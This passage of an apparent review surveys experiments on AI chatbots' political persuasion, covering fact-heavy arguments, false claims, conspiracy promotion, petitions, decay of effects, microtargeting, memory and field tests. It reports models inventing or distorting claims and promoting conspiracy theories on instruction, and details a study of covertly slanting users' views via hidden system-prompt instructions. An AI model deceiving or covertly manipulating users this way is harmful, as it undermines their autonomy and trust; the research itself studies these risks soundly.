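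Chen and colleagues found more direct evidence that telling a chatbot to supply facts does not always make it more persuasive. They used the same instruction as the British researchers, and overall it brought no improvement. It raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 pp but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0 pp. Opinions did not change more in conversations with more sources and numbers, but they did in conversations where the chatbot suggested a concrete action, such as calling a state representative. This may be because chatbots make such suggestions mainly to people who are already changing their minds.

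Lin and colleagues forbade some chatbots to use facts, and concluded that facts and evidence made AI more persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a chatbot worse in other ways. Supplying more claims seems to make many models more persuasive, though how much depends on the model.

The experiments also do not show why more claims would persuade people. Each claim could strengthen the case a little, or a longer list could be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular person. People might also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. This last possibility is closest to manipulation, because a chatbot could then persuade people with claims they never evaluate.

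### False claims and conspiracy theories

In the 2025 British experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts reduced the accurate share of its claims from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or about seven, were inaccurate. The average across all versions was 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

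The false claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than what makes the AI persuasive. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. According to The Good Men Project, David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts to invent them.

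Participants rarely noticed when their partner made false claims. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of a partner's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought the partner had lied or made things up. If people check what they hear, as Mercier's theory holds, the correlation should have been stronger. People may check well when they have time and other sources, but these participants had to judge dozens of unfamiliar claims in about 15 minutes.

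Costello and colleagues studied deliberate deception. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had an AI argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, they used a version of GPT-4o from which researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. This model raised belief by 13.6 points on a 0–100 scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. Ordinary GPT-4o was almost as willing to promote the theories and had similar effects. Participants also rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative and less adversarial than the one that debunked them.

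The AI had some advantages when it argued for the truth. Arguing against a theory shifted 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for one. In the last experiment, participants also wrote a social media post and said how likely they were to share it. The proportion who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after the AI argued against it, and rose by at most 8.8 points, which was not statistically significant, after the AI argued for it. People who come to believe a false story may therefore hesitate to repeat it, which would limit how far a campaign could spread beyond those who talked to the chatbot.

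A simple precaution also weakened the effect. When Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when debunking them hardly changed. In about 15% of the conversations, it did not argue for the theory at all and often argued against it instead. The remaining effect shows that such an instruction has limits, because a chatbot can support a false conclusion by selecting true facts and leaving out their context.

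Companies' own safeguards varied widely. In the last experiment, the researchers told four newer models to promote the theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions and lowered belief by 14 points.

Corrections also worked. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the researchers admitted the deceit and corrected everyone affected immediately. After a covert campaign, opponents would have to discover the deception and then reach the same people.

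Doubts about an AI can make it less persuasive even when nobody corrects its claims. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that people were harder to persuade when they thought the AI was biased, and Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a short lesson in AI literacy also reduced persuasion. A party leader who told supporters that a chatbot was biased might therefore protect them from its false claims but also stop them from accepting its true ones.

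### From opinions to actions

Someone may agree with a chatbot without acting on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted a signature only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

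The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Instructing the model to supply information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign, with an effect of 16.2 percentage points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act had an effect of 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies had an effect of 23.7 points. The researchers found no correlation between a version's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, but they could compare only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they might have missed a moderate relationship.

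The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. An AI campaign could therefore affect politics by getting one side's existing supporters to act, even if opinion polls hardly changed.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested donations. They gave participants a £1 bonus that they could keep or give to Save the Children, and recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 or signing a petition takes little commitment, and a person who will do either may not switch their vote.

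### How long the effects last

Much of the change fades, as we would expect from Zaller's model. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues waited longer, questioning 2,782 of their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

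The remaining 1.9 pp is evidence that at least some participants had changed their minds and were not just trying to please the researchers. But the size of the decline is a problem for anyone who wants to change mass opinion with a single conversation. A campaign would have to reach people shortly before a vote or keep talking to them. Barnes's argument about AI companions depends on repeated conversations, and these experiments don't show whether the effects of such conversations add up or level off, or whether people start to resist. The decline also counts against Kunievsky's assumption that opinion stays where an elite has moved it.

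### What paid participants cannot show

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues say that perhaps the most important limit on their findings is the difficulty of holding people's attention outside a paid survey, because people may have little interest in long, fact-filled political discussions. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) add in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion imposes the message on people and does not consider whether they see such outreach as legitimate. Payment gives participants a reason to stay in a conversation they might otherwise leave because they resent the chatbot's approach.

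People who join paid studies may also differ from those who don't. The AI was more persuasive than humans in 45 of 49 subgroups, including groups with different political views, but everyone in those subgroups had agreed to take part. Field experiments, such as one that lasted eight weeks, come closer to everyday use.

The human persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the participants, so the results do not show that AI can out-persuade a friend, doctor or party leader whom people already trust. Participants also usually heard only one side. In an election, a voter who had just talked to one party's chatbot could see the rival party's advertisements that evening, or ask another chatbot whether the first one was right.

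## Experiments on tailoring messages to the individual

The chatbots in the British experiments could shift people's views without any personal data about them, and adding such data improved the results by less than 1 percentage point, a smaller gain than many people would have expected. Microtargeting means using data about people to choose which message to send to each of them. Concern about it grew after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data on 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 US election. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) describe a newer worry that a language model could write a separate message for every voter, fitted to that person's values and weaknesses.

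Tailoring gives a persuader an advantage only if it works better than a good message that everyone could receive. Researchers use the word "personalisation" for at least four different things:

- fitting a message to someone's age, job, party and similar facts
- fitting it to their personality or moral values
- answering the reasons they give for their own opinion
- remembering them from one conversation to the next, over months

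A campaign can find many demographic facts in voter databases, but it has to infer personality from questionnaires or from online behaviour such as Facebook likes. It usually has to ask people why they hold their views, and it can build up a memory of someone over months only if that person keeps coming back.

### What to compare a tailored message with

Suppose a city council wants support for a congestion charge, which people rate from 0 to 100. Those who see no message give it 50 on average. The council has five generic messages, which raise the average by 1, 2, 3, 3 and 6 points. It also has an AI that writes a message for each resident, and these tailored messages raise the average to 56. The value of tailoring then seems to depend on what the comparison group saw:

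| What the comparison group saw | Its average rating | Apparent gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 50 | 6 points |
| A message tailored to somebody else | 52 | 4 points |
| A generic message picked at random | 53 | 3 points |
| The best generic message | 56 | None |

All four comparisons are correct, but only the last one shows whether the council needs to know anything about its residents. *Does Microtargeting Work* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) used a random message as the baseline. Each person in an online survey saw one of five advertisements against Joe Biden. The control group saw advertisements picked at random, and their answers trained a model to predict viewers' opinions of Biden after each advertisement. Beating a random advertisement would not prove that a campaign needed to target anyone, because a campaign that had tested all five could have shown everyone the strongest.

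Tailoring can beat the best generic message only if different messages work best on different people. Say the council's best generic message is about clean air, and it raises support by 8 points among parents and 4 among shopkeepers, an average of 6 if the groups are the same size. If a message about quicker deliveries raised support by 6 points among shopkeepers, sending each group its own message would raise the average to 7. But if clean air were also the best message for shopkeepers, tailoring would gain nothing. Hackenburg and Margetts cite a body of research in which political messages moved different groups in broadly similar ways. That finding is the main reason to expect little from microtargeting.

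### Age, party and other facts

In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) compared targeted advertisements with a demanding baseline, showing everybody the single best advertisement. They tested advertisements about two US policies in advance, then used machine learning to predict which would work best on which people. Choosing an advertisement by a single attribute, such as party, was about 70% more effective than the baseline. But the advantage varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment, which represented a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that adding more attributes brought no further benefit. The 70% is also relative, so if the best single advertisement moved people by 2 points, the targeted ones would move them by 3.4.

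Tappin and colleagues chose among existing advertisements. Hackenburg and Margetts instead had GPT-4 write new messages on the spot. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation, religion and party. For one group, GPT-4 used one to nine of these facts to write each person a 200-word argument. Other groups read a generic argument by GPT-4, an argument tailored to the wrong facts, or nothing. The table shows the effect of each message, in percentage points, compared with no message.

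| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Fitted to the wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| All four, weighted by precision | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

Overall, the gap between tailored and generic messages could easily have arisen by chance. The generic messages did significantly better on China and NATO. Using nine facts to tailor a message worked no better than using one. The tailored messages had more effect on people aged 46 or over than on younger people.

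Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may be the same for everyone. GPT-4 may also have been wrong about what particular groups believe, or have stereotyped them in ways their members found off-putting.

In their data, messages fitted to the wrong facts also had only half the effect of generic ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports a similar pattern in appeals for donations. Appeals aimed at the wrong demographic group consistently did worst, while correctly tailored appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. A campaign with an out-of-date voter database might therefore do better to send everyone generic messages.

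Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared tailoring with conversation. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on politics in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against people's existing views in a generic message, in a message based on their demographics and politics, or in a six-turn conversation that also used this information. In another conversation format, GPT-4 made no arguments and encouraged people to reflect on their own conflicting beliefs. Every version shifted people's views by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, except that the reflective conversation had no significant effect on views about immigration. No version was clearly better than the generic message. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points, but could have missed one below 1.5.

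Argyle and colleagues had an AI summarise each message's core argument in a sentence, to check that the versions differed only as intended. The tailored and generic messages made much the same arguments in different words. The experiments are therefore good evidence that rewording an argument to suit someone's demographics adds little, but weaker evidence about the effect of giving that person a different argument.

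### Personality and moral values

Research on tailoring messages to personality has produced more favourable results, but much of it measured something other than a change of opinion. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small experiments with 1,788 people in total. ChatGPT wrote advertisements, political appeals and health messages to match psychological characteristics such as personality traits, and these had significantly more influence than non-personalised ones. The outcomes included how persuasive people found a message and how much they would pay for a product.

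*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon et al., 2024) found small but consistent effects in four studies of political advertisements matched to personality. Participants rated each advertisement's persuasiveness on a five-point scale. To illustrate what a small effect could mean, the researchers simulated the responses of 100,000 people and counted those whose ratings passed the midpoint as persuaded. By this measure, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match persuaded 2,490 more of the simulated people.

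That number does not mean 2,490 extra votes, because someone can find an advertisement persuasive and still disagree with it, or agree with it already. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes for this reason. It cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations. Even a stated intention to vote may be misleading. Argyle and colleagues point to earlier microtargeting research that found different effects on support for a party, voting intentions and actual votes. The simulation also compares well-matched advertisements with badly matched ones, so it doesn't show how well-matched advertisements would do against the best generic one.

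Warning people that an advertisement is tailored to their personality may not remove whatever advantage the tailoring gives it. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) added pop-up warnings to such advertisements in three studies, reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. The advertisements kept their advantage over those not tailored to the viewer's personality.

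Teeny and Matz also cautioned in a letter against treating Hackenburg and Margetts's result as proof that AI cannot make messages more persuasive by personalising them. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, noting that they had tested one model with one set of instructions and that their result might be a lower bound on what AI could do with personal data.

*Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) tested AI conversations tailored to people's moral values. In November 2024, the researchers gave 2,877 Americans a questionnaire about five values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. About half then discussed transgender rights with GPT-4o, which framed its case around the values each person ranked highly. With someone who respected authority, for example, it might cite the American Medical Association's position. After about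 six exchanges, support for transgender rights was between 0.09 and 0.29 standard deviations higher than in the control group, depending on the measure. A week later the effects were smaller, and most were no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the many people who had dropped out.

The control group had no conversation, as in the first row of the council's table, so the experiment shows that the conversation as a whole worked but not that the moral matching helped. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge this. They found that people changed their views more when the AI's arguments fitted their values more closely, but they did not assign the closeness of the match at random, so people who were already responding well may have made it easier for the AI to talk about their values. In the 2025 British experiments, moral reframing did worse than a basic instruction to persuade.

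### Why personal data helped GPT-4 in debates

The best-known result in favour of personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 Americans took part in short written debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person defended a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent was given the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

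The odds that people came to agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with these six facts than when it was a human without them. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Put another way, when GPT-4 and the human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

But this comparison both replaces a human with GPT-4 and supplies the personal data. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% compared with the same human opponents, which was not significant. Dividing one result by the other (1.812 ÷ 1.219) suggests that the data alone raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. That is still a large effect, but it is based on 150 debates of each kind and was only just significant (*p* = 0.04). If the data made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 25 experiments.

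*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives 81.2% as the gain over "a persuader operating without personalization data", without mentioning that this persuader was human. It also describes a consensus that personalisation plays a decisive role, but the results of Argyle and colleagues and of Hackenburg and Margetts contradict this.

GPT-4 benefited from demographic facts in these debates but not in the other experiments. One possible reason is how it used them. Salvi and colleagues found no clear difference in writing style between GPT-4 with and without the data, and suspect that it used the data to choose which issues to raise. That explanation would fit the results of Argyle and colleagues, whose tailored messages kept the same arguments and were no more persuasive.

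The length of the replies may matter too. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate. Knowing something about the listener could help a persuader with so little space choose the right argument. A chatbot that makes 25 claims in a conversation can include arguments for many kinds of people.

The debate format may also have affected the result. People who had to defend a side tended to become more attached to it, and only GPT-4 with personal data overcame this tendency. Its effect was positive but not statistically significant on the topics where people held the strongest opinions, which weakens the case for expecting such large gains on the issues that decide elections.

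### Answering a person's own reasons

Two people of the same age, party and personality may oppose nuclear power for different reasons. If one worries about waste and the other about cost, the same argument is unlikely to satisfy both. In *When Information Affects Attitudes*, Velez, Liu and Clifford (2025) used a language model to find out which belief each person considered central to a strongly held attitude. They then showed each person either a factual argument against that belief, an argument against a relevant belief the person had not mentioned, or unrelated material.

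Suppose someone opposes nuclear power mainly because of the waste. An argument aimed at that central belief might explain how engineers store waste, while an argument aimed at another belief might address the risk of accidents. In two experiments, both kinds of argument weakened the belief they targeted, and the change was still there a week later. But arguments against the central belief changed people's overall attitudes more, and for longer. This helps explain why fact-checks often correct a belief without changing a person's political position, since the position may never have depended on that belief.

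The comparison still doesn't include the best generic argument. If most opponents of nuclear power worry about waste, a campaign could send everyone the same argument about waste storage and persuade most of the people that tailored messages would, without asking anyone their reasons. Asking individuals is most useful when their reasons vary widely and are hard to guess.

A language model achieved a much larger gain by tailoring campaign advertisements to the issues that people said mattered most to them. In a hypothetical election, these audio advertisements raised support for a candidate by more than 10 percentage points compared with a generic advertisement about affordability, which had been a top performer in the 2024 US campaign. The effect might be smaller in a real election, where voters would already know something about the candidates. Advertisements tailored to demographics or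 personality had mixed results. Both lines of research suggest that a persuader learns more from what people say they care about than from their age or personality type.

People who disagree with a chatbot will often explain why, so it can learn this without a database. That may be one reason why extra data added so little in the British experiments. Even the chatbots that the researchers called non-personalised could read each participant's replies and answer their objections. The experiments measured what a file of personal facts adds to a conversation that is already partly personal, so they don't show that adapting to the listener is useless.

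### Remembering someone over time

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when people return to the same chatbot. For five days, 992 participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for advice about relationships. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations. A second group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about their personality, hobbies and life events. The third group's started each day with no information about them.

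People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and rated it as more competent and useful. Personalisation made no detectable difference to any of this. After one session, people with a personalised chatbot reported being less willing to take its advice, but the gap narrowed later in the week. The researchers suggest that people may find a chatbot intrusive if it seems to know them before they know it. But the instructions to personalise replies may have been the cause, because on the first day the memory group's chatbot had only those instructions and no earlier conversations to draw on.

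Memory did appear to affect what people told the chatbot. People in every group revealed more personal details over time, but the increase was faster in the memory group, although these people did not report being more open. In a separate task at the end, they also accepted slightly more of the AI's plausible suggestions than the group without personalisation did, but were no more likely to accept impossible ones. The researchers had not planned some of these analyses in advance, so the findings need confirmation. An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues summarise, found that access to past conversations made people more likely to see a chatbot as a friend than as a tool.

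Neither result is about political persuasion, and five days is a short relationship. None of the experiments described here tested whether an assistant that had talked with someone for months could change their political opinions more than a stranger could. This is the main gap in the evidence, and Barnes's argument about AI companions depends on it. Kellogg Insight describes a framework by Teeny and Matz for studying personalised AI persuasion, which includes whether messages are interactive and whether they are repeated. An assistant with a long memory would combine interaction with repetition, so it could learn which arguments had failed and try others.

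A chatbot with a long memory would also know things that make manipulation easier. The chatbot in the railway example could exploit a voter's worry about an ill mother only because the voter had mentioned her. If it had a long memory, it could use a remark the voter made months earlier and had since forgotten.

Researchers could test the effect of memory on persuasion by giving some people an assistant that remembers them and others one that doesn't, then having both assistants argue for the same policy after several months. Both groups would need to be equally familiar with their assistants, since people in the five-day study grew closer to the chatbot whether or not it remembered them.

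## Field experiments on persuasion in everyday conditions

In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign people to receive a message or not, but study them in ordinary life, where they can ignore the message or never come across it. Political scientists have run such experiments on campaigns run by people for decades. In 2026, researchers ran one on a chatbot that people used for everyday tasks.

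### What campaigns achieve without AI

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) adds nine new experiments to 40 earlier studies of American campaigns' letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements. The table shows the average effects in the earlier studies, mostly on people the campaign reached.

| Type of vote and timing | Effect on people's choice | 95% confidence interval |
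|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 pp | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 pp | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 pp | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Party primary | 4.5 pp | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measure | 3.2 pp | 1.4 to 5.0 |

An effect of 0.13 pp means that a campaign wins over about one voter in 800, and Kalla and Broockman conclude that the best estimate of the effect of late contact in a general election is zero. The effect in their own experiments also averaged zero, even though the canvassers asked each voter which issue mattered most to them and then compared the candidates' records on that issue.

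Kalla and Broockman think campaign contact has little effect in general elections because most voters already know which party they prefer and, by the last weeks, have heard the arguments they care to remember. Ballot measures and primaries don't offer a choice between parties, so a new argument has more influence. Rival campaigns can't have hidden a real effect by replying to the same voters, because they didn't know whom the researchers had assigned to be contacted. The main exception to the finding was a race in which a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and opponents spent heavily on finding the voters who would object to it. If AI persuasion works like other campaign contact, it should have more influence on an obscure referendum than on a presidential race.

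Political advertisements have small effects even on people who are made to watch them. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. They ran 59 randomised survey experiments, not field experiments, in which people watched a campaign advertisement or one for car insurance and then answered questions. The campaign advertisements changed a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 pp, though the change in voting intentions was not statistically significant. Effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested digital advertisements in the field. They showed the advertisements more than 1.1 million times, compared precincts' election results, and also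 found a small effect.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

A campaign that wants to use a chatbot must first get people to talk to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, therefore estimate the first two steps of Zaller's model separately. They work out what it costs to get one person to receive a message, and then divide by the proportion of recipients who accept it:

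cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who change their view

Two survey experiments with 10,417 people measured the share who change their view. In the first, some participants talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that residents pay. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, of which about 5 points remained five weeks later. The second experiment compared a newer model with ordinary campaign advertisements on three issues, and the chatbot had no consistent advantage.

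People pay less attention to an advertisement outside a survey than in one. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain if the video ran as an advertisement on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, because real campaigns usually have very small effects. This reduced their estimate of the lasting effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one person in 2,000. At $50 per 1,000 views, each view costs 5 cents, so persuading one voter costs $100.

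For the chatbot, they bought real conversations in three ways and assumed that each would have the full 5 pp effect.

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram (Meta) advertisements inviting people to chat | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisements offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | $53 |
| A website where people take paid surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

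Running the AI cost about 5 cents per conversation in the first trial, so nearly all the money went on getting people's attention. In *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, Hedrih (2026) reports a range of $48 to $75 in the version that the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* later published.

These figures don't establish that chatbots are cheaper. The researchers reduced the advertisement's estimated effect by 99% but didn't reduce the chatbot's, a limitation they acknowledge. If the advertisement kept 14% of its effect, the experts' middle answer, it would persuade 0.7% of viewers and cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot methods. People recruited through Meta also seemed less willing to engage with the chatbot than people on the survey website, so its real effect may be smaller than 5 percentage points. But AI has improved since, and in later experiments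 by Chen and colleagues, newer chatbots changed about 1.5 times as many people's views on the same college policy as a campaign video did. If that advantage lasted for weeks, the cheapest chatbot method would cost about $32 per persuaded voter instead of $48.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that traditional methods are easier to scale. The survey website has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. A month of YouTube advertisements would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000.

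Both methods would therefore persuade roughly one person for every 2,000 who saw the advertisement. The case for traditional methods is that YouTube already sells tens of millions of views a month, whereas the chatbot estimate is based on 73 conversations. Someone who changes their mind about college fees may still vote the same way, so even $100 may not be enough to win a vote in a contest between parties.

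### A chatbot that people already use

An AI company's users start conversations with its model themselves, so the company could try to persuade all of them at little extra cost by adding a hidden instruction to the system prompt. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much such an instruction would achieve.

Researchers built a chatbot with the features of a commercial assistant, including web search, voice conversations and image generation. It normally ran on DeepSeek V3.2, but users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in 1,000, even though the study paid participants.

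For the first four weeks, participants earned money by using the chatbot for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Those who already used another AI could bring over a summary of their preferences. Over this period their average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random:

- 1,422 used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone
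- 1,106 used the same chatbot without the hidden instruction
- 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one overtly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end

The researchers chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy case for persuasion. Few politicians talk about it, so many Americans have no firm view, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money. AI companies also have a plausible interest in it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

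Under the hidden instruction, the chatbot was to mention basic income only when a conversation already touched on a subject such as work, taxes or poverty, and to add one or two sentences for or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation. A second AI model looked for mentions that seemed forced and removed those that came at the end of a reply. The researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked.

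After eight weeks, 2,566 participants answered three questions about basic income. All then had one more conversation, which was about autumn for everyone except the group assigned to the overt argument.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views on basic income | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
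| Shift in the share supporting $1,500 a month | 1 pp | 21 pp |
| Rise in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Rise in feeling that it was biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

The covert effect was only just statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from zero to 0.069 SD, and the 1 percentage point shift in support could easily have arisen by chance. Seven weekly surveys detected no effect and no sign that one was building.

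### Why the covert effect was so small

The models could persuade people about basic income. In a separate test with 1,000 people, one overt conversation moved views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. The difficulty was finding opportunities to argue and using them without arousing suspicion.

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see the argument. After five weeks, only a third had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news and put suggested questions about money on the home page. This nearly doubled the proportion, but four in ten still had not seen a mention by the end. The chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations. It would probably have had even fewer chances to raise a more prominent issue, because immigration came up in 0.3% of participants'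 conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

The 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect. To estimate the effect on people who encountered the argument, Velez and colleagues used the same division as in the carbon tax example. Assignment to the covert chatbot made people 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which it argued its assigned side, so the estimate is 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 SD (0.068 before rounding).

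This calculation assumes that the hidden instruction changed views only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. That may not be quite true, because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income but hedged. If those hedged mentions also moved people in the intended direction, 0.068 is too high. The calculation also assumes that the instruction did not make anyone less likely to hear the assigned argument, which seems safe because the ordinary chatbot almost never made that argument.

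The overt conversation had about ten times the effect of covert persuasion. Only half the covert group encountered the argument, which accounts for a factor of about two. The remaining factor of about five comes from the smaller effect on people who were reached, which was 0.068 SD for covert persuasion and 0.36 SD for the overt conversation. Velez and colleagues emphasise that persuasive conversations rarely happen in ordinary use, but the weakness of each covert conversation seems to have mattered more in their experiment than the number of people missed.

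One likely reason is that the covert arguments were shorter. When the chatbot raised basic income covertly, the sentences that named it typically came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. People who encountered the covert argument did so in fewer than three conversations on average, so many of them probably read less about basic income in eight weeks than the overt group read in one conversation.

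Timing may explain some of the remaining difference between the overt and covert effects. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately, whereas covert arguments might have been weeks old. Among people who had a conversation suited to the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. This comparison is less reliable because people who talk about money on a given day may differ from others. The researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the overt effect lasted. If it faded as quickly as in the 2025 British experiments, where about 40% remained after a month, it would have fallen to about 0.14 SD, from ten times the covert effect to four times.

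The researchers also checked whether people with more exposure moved further. Because participants who had seen many arguments might differ in other ways from those who had seen few, the researchers replayed everyone's conversations from the first four weeks with the hidden instruction added, to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening. The third of participants with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, against 0.78 in the lowest third, but their views moved no further.

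This result leaves open whether the effects of repeated persuasion accumulate. If every conversation had the same effect, the top third would have moved by about 0.05 SD and the bottom third by about 0.02 SD, a gap too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

### Covert persuasion when people raise the subject

A test on the same platform before the basic income experiment found that covert persuasion can work better when users are already discussing the subject. In July 2026, Velez and colleagues gave half of the 4,423 enrolled participants a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health. The other half got a chatbot instructed to give a balanced account. The researchers paid both groups to discuss social media with their chatbot.

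The one-sided chatbot shifted views by 0.17 SD, five times the effect of the covert arguments about basic income. The difference fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD after nine, when it was no longer significant. The researchers had not registered this test in advance, but it suggests that secrecy itself did not make the basic income arguments weak. A chatbot that users consult about a subject can argue at length without changing the topic.

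A company could therefore slant its chatbot's answers to political questions instead of inserting politics into other conversations. This approach would reach fewer people, because political questions make up a small part of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues add that people who ask such questions are probably the most politically engaged, whose views tend to be the hardest to change.

### What users noticed

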